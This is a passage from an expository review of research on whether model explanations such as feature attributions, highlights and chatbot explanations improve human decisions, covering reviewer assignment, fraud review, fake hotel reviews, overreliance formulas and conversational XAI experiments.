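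The overall gain also depends on the proportion of hard cases. Three-quarters of the questions in the experiment were hard. If only a quarter of an area chair's decisions were hard, and highlights made no difference to the others, a gain of 12 points on the hard ones would be a gain of 3 points overall.

The experiment involved no area chairs, editors, submissions or reviewer profiles. An area chair often knows the field and some of the candidates, chooses from many more than three, and has to consider seniority, workload and conflicts of interest. Several reviewers may be equally good, so there may be no single right answer. A reviewer's profile can list dozens of papers, and highlighting every match in them would make the profile unreadable.

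### Trying the idea on real assignments

Kim and colleagues adapted the semantic method for peer review in a tool called R2P2. The user enters a submission's title and abstract and a link to a reviewer's publication list. The tool ranks the reviewer's papers by similarity to the submission, then shows pairs of similar sentences from the abstracts. Users can also choose a sentence from the submission and see the closest sentences in any of the reviewer's papers.

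The team asked a few colleagues to use R2P2 to rate five pairings of papers and reviewers from the dataset by Stelmakh and colleagues. The raters particularly liked seeing the titles of the reviewer's most relevant papers, which are easy to miss in a long publication list. The sentence pairs were less reliable, as some matched only the general opening sentences of two abstracts, which are little help in telling whether a reviewer can judge the details. The interviews were informal, had no comparison group and did not measure whether the ratings were right.

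The closest thing to a field test was at ACL 2023, where area chairs saw reasons for their reviewers' assignments. The organisers had replaced most of the usual text matching with keywords. Authors stated their paper's subject, type of contribution and language, and reviewers stated which of these they could review. Only about 1% of reviews came from assignments that relied on text similarity. The reasons shown were therefore the criteria the matching program had used, and no separate explainer had to reconstruct them. The display also warned the area chair when a paper's language or type of contribution was outside the reviewer's stated interests, and it linked to the reviewer's most similar papers.

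Rogers and colleagues report that 73.9% of the area chairs who answered the exit survey rated the reasons 3 or 4 out of 4 for usefulness, as did 87.5% of the senior area chairs. Respondents found the titles of similar papers more useful than the numerical similarity scores, as the users of R2P2 had.

An area chair who sees the title of a paper in the wrong field can also discount the match, a mistake they could not see from a number. Only about three-quarters of ACL 2023's reviewers confirmed that their automatically collected publication lists were accurate, and one organiser's list had included papers by at least two other people with the same name.

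These ratings don't show that the reasons improved decisions, since people in the experiment also approved of highlights that made them less accurate. Only 30.5% of area chairs answered the survey, and the conference had no comparison group without reasons. Most area chairs also saw the reasons too late to choose different reviewers. The organisers asked senior area chairs to correct assignments, but few made changes, and area chairs used the reasons mainly when weighing the finished reviews. A reason can be valuable at that stage, for example when a harsh review comes from someone with no stated interest in that kind of paper, but Kim and colleagues did not test that use.

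Better explanations may not change many assignments anyway. Most senior area chairs with experience of earlier conferences said that area chairs rarely proposed changes to automatic assignments. When Rogers and colleagues asked why, a third said that area chairs did not really check. Others thought that the assignments were already good enough, that nobody could easily see which reviewers were still available, or that there were no better candidates. Explaining the affinity score would not address any of these reasons.

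As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of explanations or highlights with real area chairs or editors. In 2023, Kim and colleagues named such a trial as their next step and suggested using the ratings Stelmakh and colleagues collected as the right answers. Recent research has concentrated on improving the scores. *MERIT* (2026) uses a weighted list of the kinds of expertise a paper requires. Pan and colleagues have a language model describe each paper and reviewer by topic, method and application, then score how well the descriptions match. An area chair could read those descriptions as reasons for a match, but Pan and colleagues tested only how well the system's rankings agreed with existing expert labels, for papers from conferences held between 2006 and 2016.

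## What an explanation can add to what the person already sees

In the volcano question, the article already contained the sentence about rising rivers, and a participant with unlimited time would have found it without highlighting. The fraud analyst likewise already has the order and the score, and the explainer works out the six reasons in the box from them. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman posted in 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proves the general result that an ideal reasoner who has a model's inputs and its prediction gains nothing from an explanation of that prediction.

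### The proposition

The ideal reasoner in Guo and colleagues' argument knows exactly how often each outcome goes with each combination of facts, and always picks the action with the best expected result. Let $V$ be what the reasoner sees, $s$ the truth (such as whether an order is fraudulent), $a$ an action, and $u(a,s)$ how good that action is when the truth is $s$. The reasoner's average result is

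$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr].$$

Now let $X$ be the data on a case, $\hat Y$ the model's prediction and $Z$ the explanation. The proposition is

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}.$$

Suppose an analyst sees an order's data and the model's score, and 30% of orders with exactly that data and score are fraudulent. The explainer is a fixed procedure, so it produces the same explanation for all of those orders. The chance of fraud is still 30% after the analyst reads the explanation, so the best action doesn't change.

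The formal proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the truth, by dropping parts of it, processing it or adding noise, economists call the new signal a garbling of the original. Blackwell showed that an ideal reasoner never does better with the garbling than with the original, whatever the decision. Anyone who has the data, score and explanation can delete the explanation, and anyone who has only the data and score can run the explainer to get it back. Each package is therefore a garbling of the other, so the two must be equally valuable to an ideal reasoner.

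LIME's randomness makes no difference, because the random draws have nothing to do with fraud, and Blackwell's theorem allows for noise.

The same argument applies to the score. The model computes it from the data, so an ideal reasoner who has all the data gains nothing from it. Yet the score raised the analysts' accuracy by 5.6 points in the second fraud experiment. It is therefore consistent with the proposition that explanations could help people too. Any benefit would have to come from the ways in which people fall short of ideal reasoning.

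### What the proposition assumes

An explanation can give people new facts unless they already see everything the model uses. If a fraud model uses the number of cards a customer has tried this week and the analyst's screen leaves that out, an explanation that mentions it gives the analyst a new fact.

The explanation also has to come only from the case and the prediction. Guo and colleagues count explanations by example, which show similar past cases, as meeting this condition because a fixed rule picks the examples. An ideal reasoner already knows everything that past cases could teach, but a real analyst might learn something from seeing that a nearly identical order turned out to be fraudulent.

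The least realistic assumption is that the reasoner knows all the odds and can calculate with them instantly. No analyst knows how often fraud occurs among three-day-old accounts that ship to a different city. The model has estimated such rates from a very large number of orders, and an explanation might give the analyst some of that information, although the score already conveys most of it.

### A reader who can open one field

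An invented case shows how an explanation can help someone without telling them anything new. The case has ten fields of data and two equally likely answers. Only one field is informative, and anyone who reads it is right 90% of the time. The other nine are useless, so a person who reads one of those is right 50% of the time. Without a model score, a rushed reader who has time to open only one field and picks it at random is right 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54% of the time.

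| | No highlight | Highlight on the decisive field | Highlight on another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed reader | 54% | 90% | 50% |
| Ideal reader | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A good highlight raises the rushed reader's accuracy by 36 percentage points, and a bad one lowers it by 4. A patient reader who opens all ten fields would be right 90% of the time whatever the highlight, but a good one would let them stop after the first field.

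If the highlight is on the decisive field in a share $q$ of cases, the rushed reader's accuracy is 50% + 40% × $q$. This is better than picking a field at random if $q$ is above 10%. But if the reader also has a model score that is right 80% of the time, following the highlight instead of the score improves accuracy only if $q$ is above 75%.

Another difficulty is that feature attributions point to whatever moved the score. If the model makes good use of the decisive field, its score is right about 90% of the time, and the person gains nothing by opening that field. If the model relies on the worthless fields, the attribution points to those. An attribution can raise accuracy mainly when the model uses the right field but less well than the person would, as with the parcel-collection point. How often that happens in fraud review is unknown.

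Guo and colleagues describe several ways people can fall short of the ideal. Some, like the rushed reader, may take in the data only imprecisely and gain from an explanation that is easier to absorb. Others may know the odds but sometimes choose badly. They can compare the explanation with what they know about the task to judge how likely the prediction is to be right. But people who know nothing about how the data or the predictions relate to the truth have no basis for judging either. An explanation can help them only if it contains information about the answer itself, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

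### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, using the ideal reasoner as a benchmark. The last column gives each quantity for the rushed reader, again without a model score.

| Value | How to calculate it | Ten-field case |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Ideal reasoner with the case data, minus ideal reasoner who knows only the overall odds | 90 − 50 = 40 points |
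| Human-complementary | Ideal reasoner with the data and the person's decision, minus ideal reasoner with only the person's decision | 90 − 54 = 36 points |
| Behavioural | People with the explanation, minus people without it | +36 or −4 points |

The theoretical value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. Researchers can check it before they pay for an experiment. If even an ideal reasoner gains little from looking at the individual case, no explanation of the case is likely to help much. The human-complementary value is the part of the theoretical value that people don't already get from the data on their own. Only the behavioural value requires showing people an explanation, and researchers tried to measure this added effect in the fraud experiments.

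An earlier version of the paper gives an example about house prices. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material cuts an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the reasoner already has a human's estimate of the price, the same facts cut the error by only 9 points. People had already used much of this information in their estimates, so an explanation could add less.

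The revised paper also splits the theoretical value into what an explanation reveals about the answer on its own and what the reader must still get from the data. In an example with chest X-rays and a biopsy decision, the theoretical value is about 0.12, or a quarter of what an ideal reasoner scores without looking at the patient. Explanations that show similar cases contained more information on their own than LIME or SHAP did, but all of them contained far less than the full data.

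Choosing an explainer by that ranking would be a mistake. A highlight that names the decisive field without showing its contents has zero value on its own, because it reveals nothing about the answer, but it still adds 36 points for the rushed reader. Guo and colleagues warn that the ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

The clearest positive behavioural value in their paper comes from data that Lai and Tan (2018) collected on fake hotel reviews in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Half of the 1,600 reviews were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers had invented the rest. A simple linear model that used only which words a review contained correctly classified 87% of the 320 reviews held back for testing.

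Lai and Tan recruited 80 online participants for each version of the display. Each person saw three practice reviews with the answers, then judged whether 20 more were genuine or fake and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Some saw a heatmap that used shades of blue to mark the ten words with the most weight in the model. The shades didn't show whether a word counted toward genuine or fake. Others saw two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake.

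| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and prediction | 61.9% |
| Review, prediction and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Review, prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Review, prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues estimate the behavioural value of the heatmap at 0.10 and of the similar reviews at 0.08. These figures match the gaps between the people who saw each explanation and those who saw the review and the prediction without one (10.6 and 7.8 points). The gaps to the people who saw only the review are about twice as large. So the baseline was the group that saw the prediction without an explanation, and the gain is the effect of adding the explanation.

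However, a heatmap that coloured ten random words had a behavioural value of 0.07. It contained no information about the review or the model, so about two-thirds of the real heatmap's benefit seems to have come from something other than its content.

The likely cause is that seeing any heatmap made people follow the model more often. Participants followed 78.7% of the predictions when they saw the real heatmap and 73.4% when they saw the random one. If they had followed 78.7% of predictions without any sense of which ones were right, they would have been correct on 0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13% = 71.2% of reviews. Their actual accuracy was 72.5%, so following an accurate model more often could account for nearly all of the gain. If the model had been less accurate than the people using it, the same heatmap would probably have lowered their accuracy.

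The label-only group also wasn't told how accurate the model was, which any sensible organisation would tell its staff. One sentence stating the accuracy did at least as well as the heatmap. But that sentence may have persuaded people more than it informed them, because Lai and Tan found that people followed the model more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing.

Highlighting words without showing a prediction tests more directly whether drawing attention to them helps. Accuracy was slightly but statistically significantly higher with the heatmap than with the review alone, though still below the 61.9% that people reached with a prediction alone. Some participants had noticed in the practice reviews that fakes often used "my" and "I", and they looked for the same pattern later. Lai and Tan suspect that the heatmap would not have helped without those practice reviews. The rushed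 reader in the ten-field case can interpret the decisive field once it is open, but most people don't know how to use pronouns to judge whether a hotel review is fake.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and found that the explanations had a behavioural value of about zero. People can do that task well by reading the review, so highlights can add less.

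### Replacing the person with a second model

Experiments with people are expensive, so Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed a cheaper screening test called a simulated user evaluation, or SimEval. The researcher assembles many examples of exactly what a participant would see, each paired with the right answer. The researcher then trains a machine-learning model, called the agent, to predict the answer from the display, and measures its accuracy on new examples. If the agent is much more accurate with one explanation than with another, the first explanation contains more usable information and is a more promising candidate for an experiment with people.

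In one of their tests, Chen and colleagues asked whether a model's output would rise if a particular input increased. They trained the agent on 1,000 examples and asked online workers the same kind of question, with 20 workers for each display.

| Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The agent's results correctly showed that LIME was the only helpful explanation of the three. But the agent's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well people would do, and Chen and colleagues warn against using it as one. They also advise ignoring small differences between explanations. For example, the agent appeared to do slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, but people did not.

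In all three tasks in their paper, the questions are about the model itself: what it will output, how it responds to a change, or whether its training data had a fault. In the task above, each question was about a different model, so the explanation gave the agent information it could not get elsewhere. A fraud analyst instead has to answer a question about the order. In that case the proposition applies, and a simulated user that learned perfectly would do equally well with any explanation or none.

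### The simulated fraud analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran SimEvals on the orders from the second fraud experiment. For each explainer, they trained a random forest on 1,000 orders and tested it on the 500 that the analysts had reviewed with that explainer. The forest's inputs were the order, the score and the six reasons. Another forest had only the order and the score as inputs. The measure was again PDR, where lower is better.

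| What the simulated user saw | PDR | 90% interval | PDR of the retailer's model on the same orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 5.4–8.7% | 10.2% |
| Order, score and SHAP | 8.1% | 5.2–10.5% | 10.9% |
| Order and score | 9.7% | 4.7–12.7% | 13.3% |
| Order, score and LIME | 10.3% | 6.1–13.1% | 16.4% |

The intervals overlap heavily, so no explainer reliably beat the score alone. The same was true with the analysts. Martin and colleagues note that LIME came last with both simulated and real users.

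That ranking probably reflects the orders more than the explainers. Each simulated user faced a different batch of 500 orders, and some batches were harder than others. The last column shows that the PDR of the retailer's model, which never uses an explanation, ranged from 10.2% to 16.4%. Compared with that model, simulated users cut losses by 37% with LIME, 30% with TreeInterpreter, 27% with no explanation and 26% with SHAP. These differences are also well within the range of chance.

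The simulation therefore agrees with the experiment but doesn't explain why the analysts gained nothing. The boxes may have held no information beyond the order and the score, as the proposition implies. But a forest trained on only 1,000 orders is far from an ideal reasoner, and a box that picked out the right inputs could have helped it. With about 75 frauds in each test batch, the simulation could have missed such an effect even if it were large enough to be useful. TreeInterpreter's PDR was about a quarter lower than the score-only figure, which would be a valuable saving if the difference is real.

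The forest also differs from an analyst in the way that matters most here. It uses every field of every order and has no time limit, so it can't show whether a box would direct a busy person to the right part of the page. Its predictions matched the analysts' decisions on individual orders no better than the model score did.

The results suggest that the analysts had room to improve. Across the three explainers, they approved 145 orders that the simulated users classed as fraud. Martin and colleagues' figures imply that 54 of those (37%) were fraudulent, well above the 21% at which declining an order becomes more profitable than approving it. Among the orders that both approved, under 8% were fraudulent. The analysts apparently passed over warning signs on the screen, even when shown six reasons. The evidence is mixed, though, because the simulated user lost slightly more than the analysts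 did in the score-only arm.

Martin and colleagues also tried hiding the order and giving the forest only the score and the six reasons. PDR hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%). It rose from 8.1% to 9.7% with SHAP and from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME, the only statistically significant increase. Showing analysts a short list in place of the full order might therefore save time, but it would be risky. In interviews, the analysts said that when an order looks legitimate, they consider all of its features similarly important, and a list of six would leave most of them out.

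### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer.

Their main example is a maze. The model predicts that there is a path to the exit and draws it. Finding a path may take minutes, but anyone can trace the drawn one in seconds to see whether it crosses a wall. The person accepts the paths that pass and spends time only on the mazes where the model failed. This check can confirm that a path exists, but a faulty drawing doesn't prove that there is none.

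Even a bad model can be useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly and is helped by a model that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the model is right, they accept those answers and classify the rest themselves. Their accuracy rises to 10% + 0.9 × 80% = 82%.

The form of an explanation matters less than whether it lets the reader tell if the model's answer is right. If a model's answer is that Einstein was born in Ulm, and it highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. If a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read to the end, where the reviewer may say the film was terrible. The explanation doesn't have to be faithful to how the model reached its answer,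 since a drawn path is just as easy to check if the model found the answer some other way.

Lists of important features rarely show whether a prediction is correct. Fok and Weld give two reasons why they also do poorly at exposing mistakes. The reason behind a wrong prediction can be plausible, and a person who notices a bad reason may reject a prediction that is correct. Sometimes the data don't determine the outcome, so nobody can use them to verify a prediction.

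Fok and Weld list 29 published comparisons as evidence. In all five where the explanation let people verify the model's prediction, the person and the model together did better than either did alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 showed complementary performance, and in those three, people also achieved it when they saw the model's prediction and confidence without the explanation. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement.

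Guo and colleagues reply that verification is too narrow a requirement. Only a person who knows nothing about the task needs an explanation that bears directly on the answer, because anyone else can combine a hint with what they already know. For example, an analyst who learns that the score is based on a parcel-collection address still can't verify that the order is honest, but has good reason to think fraud is less likely than the score indicates.

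Part of this dispute is about what counts as help. In the hotel-review experiment, heatmaps raised accuracy from 61.9% to 72.5%, a clear gain in behavioural value. Fok and Weld count the same task as a failure because people with heatmaps were still far less accurate than the model alone. The two sides are also closer on verification than they first appear, because Fok and Weld treat it as a matter of degree. They expect that drawing 90% of the path through a maze would still help, because it makes checking easier. Highlighting the decisive field could help for the same reason.

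Guo and colleagues show that an explanation can in principle help by giving people evidence about whether an answer is right, even if it doesn't make the answer easier to check, but Fok and Weld expect that such explanations rarely will. The experiments on feature attributions so far fit Fok and Weld's expectation better. In the document-matching task, SHAP's colours lowered accuracy, while the semantic highlights, which let people check the summary's claims against each article, raised it. In fraud review, the closest reviewers can get to verification is to escalate the order to a senior colleague who can contact the customer, and a list of reasons computed from the order can't replace that call.

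## How people use explained advice, right and wrong

A fraud analyst who can't verify a prediction still has to decide whether to follow it. A list of reasons can influence that choice without making the prediction easier to check, for instance by making the model look competent. Whether this improves the analyst's decisions depends on how often the model is right.

### The arithmetic of following advice

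Take a decision with two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, and a model that recommends one of them. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the model is right. Let *a* be the share of its right recommendations that the person follows, and *b* the share of its wrong ones. With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation ends up with the right answer, so

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b).$$

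Here *b* is overreliance as Johnson measures it. Suppose an explanation makes people follow the model more, raising *a* from 0.90 to 0.95 and *b* from 0.60 to 0.75.

| Model's accuracy | Explanation | Accuracy of the decisions | Share of cases where person and model agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 80% | 84% |
| 80% | Yes | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 81% | 91% |
| 50% | No | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 65% | 75% |
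| 50% | Yes | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 60% | 85% |

The same change in behaviour raises accuracy by one point with the better model and lowers it by five with the worse one. It leaves accuracy unchanged when the model is right 75% of the time. In general, an explanation improves accuracy only if *p* times the rise in *a* is larger than (1 − *p*) times the rise in *b*.

This matters because organisations tend to send people the cases in which the model is unsure. The relevant *p* is the model's accuracy on those cases, which is usually well below its overall accuracy. When *p* is 0.5, the formula reduces to ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2, which depends only on the gap between *a* and *b*. Following the model more often then helps only if people also get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

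The example assumes that *b* rises more than *a*, which is plausible because people reach many of the right answers on their own, so *a* starts high and has little room to rise. If both rose by the same amount, accuracy would still improve whenever the model was right more than half the time. A heatmap of random words could help people spot fake hotel reviews in this way.

With more than two options, the formula gives only an upper limit, because a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another wrong one. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, though some are worse than others in fraud review.

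### When the model is no better than the person

By 2020, several experiments had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in almost all of them the model alone was more accurate than the people using it, even when they had explanations. Their list includes the hotel-review and anaesthesiology experiments. When the model is more accurate than the people, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their accuracy.

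They therefore ran an experiment, published in 2021, in which people and the model were about equally accurate. Paid online participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in the US law school admission test (LSAT). The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, close to people's accuracy alone in pilot tests. Participants on the review tasks learned after each answer whether it was correct, and they earned a bonus for beating the model.

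Each condition had around 100 people. Some worked alone, some saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most supported the predicted answer. Other versions highlighted words for both answers, either always or only when the model's confidence was low. One version used phrases that a researcher picked by hand. For the LSAT questions, the team wrote short arguments for the answers because it found no automatic method that produced reasonable ones.

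On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when shown the model's prediction and confidence, and 88% when also shown LIME's highlights. People shown only the prediction and confidence achieved complementary performance, meaning they were more accurate than either unaided people or the model alone. Adding the highlights did not improve accuracy. On all three tasks, no type of explanation led to significantly better accuracy than showing the prediction and confidence alone.

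The averages combine two effects that nearly cancelled out. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so *a* and *b* in the formula both rose. On the book reviews, however, people were 5% more accurate on the model's mistakes when they saw explanations than when they saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were easy to see, so participants learned to rely on the model less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book-review participants said they had mostly ignored the model, compared with 11% on the LSAT questions.

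A poor explainer can't be the whole reason for these results, because the hand-picked phrases did not help significantly more than LIME's. Showing both sides when the model's confidence was low made people agree with it less in those cases, but didn't improve their accuracy. In each set, the model was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest, so someone who rejected all 25 predictions would have discarded 18 correct ones to avoid 7 mistakes.

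### Can people read doubt from an attribution?

In principle, a feature attribution can show that a prediction is uncertain, just as a confidence number can. If the inputs that raise the score nearly cancel out those that lower it, the model's confidence is low. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this idea in 2020 in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Participants saw facts about a person from US census data and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw the model's prediction and chose between its answer and their own.

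People who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was higher. Those who saw a bar chart of SHAP values switched about equally often at every level of confidence, much like those who saw only the prediction. The chart also indicated when confidence was low, but there was no sign that people used this information. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether attributions change accuracy, but the difference in switching behavior between the chart and confidence groups was still statistically significant.

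A confidence number helps only if it matches how often the model is right. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), which reports a loan experiment with 288 people, again found that participants relied more on the model when it was confident. But in the small set of eight test cases, the model was right on only two of its four high-confidence predictions and on three of its four low-confidence ones, so participants relied on it more where it was less accurate.

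### Seeing how the model works

When people miss a model's mistake despite a LIME or SHAP explanation, the explanation may be at fault, because both methods only approximate or summarise the model. Using a simple formula that people can read for themselves as the model rules out this cause. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments that used such formulas, with 3,800 online participants.

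Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. For the ordinary apartments, all four versions gave the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from what participants were shown.

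People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, a task called forward simulation. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, most of them would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so three bathrooms added more than $1 million to the predicted price of an invented one-bedroom apartment. The formula showed the cause of the error, but participants who saw it corrected the prediction less than those who did not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

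Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because the formula gave them too much to take in. Two further experiments support this. When participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model, those with the visible formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the earlier experiments. When the screen pointed out that an apartment had an unusual layout, the disadvantage of the visible formula essentially disappeared.

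This result gives less reason to hope that explanations will show people when to override a model. The participants had a complete and accurate account of a very simple model, but it was a remark about the apartment that helped them. However, professional estate agents might have noticed the bathrooms without help, and a list of six reasons is less to read than a formula with eight terms.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

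Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of solving a problem, the effort of checking the model's answer and the risk of accepting it unchecked. If so, making wrong advice easier to check should change whether people follow it.

To illustrate the argument with an invented case, suppose that a right answer is worth 100 seconds of someone's effort and that the model is right 80% of the time. Solving the problem always gives the right answer. A person who reads the explanation can always tell whether the model is right, and solves the problem from scratch if it is wrong. The table gives each strategy's average value minus the time it takes.

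| Strategy | Easy problem (10 s to solve) | Hard problem (30 s to solve) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 80 | 80 |
| Solve it alone | 90 | 70 |
| Check an explanation that takes 25 s | 73 | 69 |
| Check an explanation that takes 5 s | 93 | 89 |

On the easy problem, a sensible person doesn't follow the model blindly even without an explanation, because solving the problem is worth more. On the hard problem, following the model is the best choice unless there is a quick explanation, and a slow one doesn't change that. Higher stakes can also change the best choice. If a right answer were worth 200 seconds, solving the hard problem alone would be worth 170 seconds and following the model 160.

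Vasconcelos and colleagues tested predictions of this kind in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people relied on wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation, as in most earlier research. On harder mazes, the explanation reduced overreliance. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand, and overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money. In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were simple and when the maze was difficult.

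These findings contradict the view that people inevitably defer to a model's advice when it comes with an explanation, but they are compatible with most of the disappointing results. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments, including the one by Bansal and colleagues, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

A maze is close to an ideal case, though, because a drawn path is easy to check. In the second fraud experiment, analysts spent about 10 seconds on the boxes from SHAP and TreeInterpreter, roughly a quarter of the time they spent on an order with only the score, and afterwards they still didn't know whether the order was fraudulent. This theory therefore gives little reason to expect the boxes to reduce overreliance.

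### People's own first judgement

When nobody can check the answer, people have to weigh the model's reasons against what they already believe. Chen and colleagues argued in 2023 that people's own intuitions determine whether an explanation leads them to override the model. An analyst can overrule the model if they recognise the address as a parcel-collection point, but without an opinion about the address they have no basis for doubting the model's reason.

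Cau and Spano summarise the results of that experiment, in which people predicted incomes. When the model was right, explanations that showed similar cases made people more accurate than having no AI help did. Explanations based on features tended to increase overreliance when the model was wrong.

Researchers can see how people weigh advice by recording their opinions before and after they receive it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, based on facts such as grades and unpaid fees. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with a feature attribution, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the 73.3% they would have scored by always copying the AI, which was right in 11 of 15 cases.

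When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected about half of the corrections they needed. The longer someone had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it.

Spillner and colleagues also found that many people hardly read the explanations. In almost half of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. Later in the research, the team hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. They had little reason to read on, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on the advice when it agreed with them.

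The form of the explanation seemed to matter more than its content. The team presented the same kind of attribution as highlighting, a bar chart or a written paragraph. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the paragraph as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Highlighting had no clear effect. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw the paragraph switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the paragraph did almost nothing to help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

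These comparisons are exploratory, and the estimate for the paragraph is very imprecise, with an interval from about 2 to 22. Some of the difference may also come from the model, because the team tested highlighting and no explanation in the first round, then paragraphs and bar charts in a second round with a new model.

### Explanations in conversation

If a written paragraph can be more persuasive than a chart, a chatbot that answers questions about a prediction might be even more persuasive. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared several such displays in an experiment with 306 people. Participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a recommendation from a model that was right on 70% of them.

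One group saw only the recommendation. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot, which for one of the groups also referred to the reasons participants had given for their first answer. The last group could type any question to a chatbot running on GPT-4, a 2023 language model. This chatbot chose a suitable explanation and put it into words.

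The published results are enough to work out *a* and *b*. The rate of agreement with the model is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Adding this to the formula for accuracy gives

$$a=\frac{\text{accuracy}+\text{agreement}-(1-p)}{2p},$$

and *b* then follows from the agreement rate. The last column shows what accuracy would be if people behaved in the same way with a model that was right only half the time.

| What participants had | Accuracy | Followed right advice (*a*) | Followed wrong advice (*b*) | Accuracy if the model were 50% right |
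|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 76% | 70% | 53% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 51% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 90% | 87% | 52% |
| Scripted chatbot using the person's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 87% | 93% | 47% |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. With the GPT-4 chatbot, the gain when the advice was right barely outweighed the loss when it was wrong, much as in the invented example at the start of this section.

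When participants were right at first and the model then gave wrong advice, they kept their answer 57% of the time on average if they saw only the recommendation, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chatbot. Of the groups given explanations, the GPT-4 group was also the worst at naming the features that mattered most to the model. Its sessions averaged 62 minutes, compared with 22 for people who saw only the recommendation, for a gain of one point in accuracy.

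He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up to their registered plan, and current language models may behave differently. But more fluent explanations are unlikely to help, because the GPT-4 chatbot used the same explanation methods as the scripted ones, and better prose could not supply what those methods left out about whether an applicant would repay.

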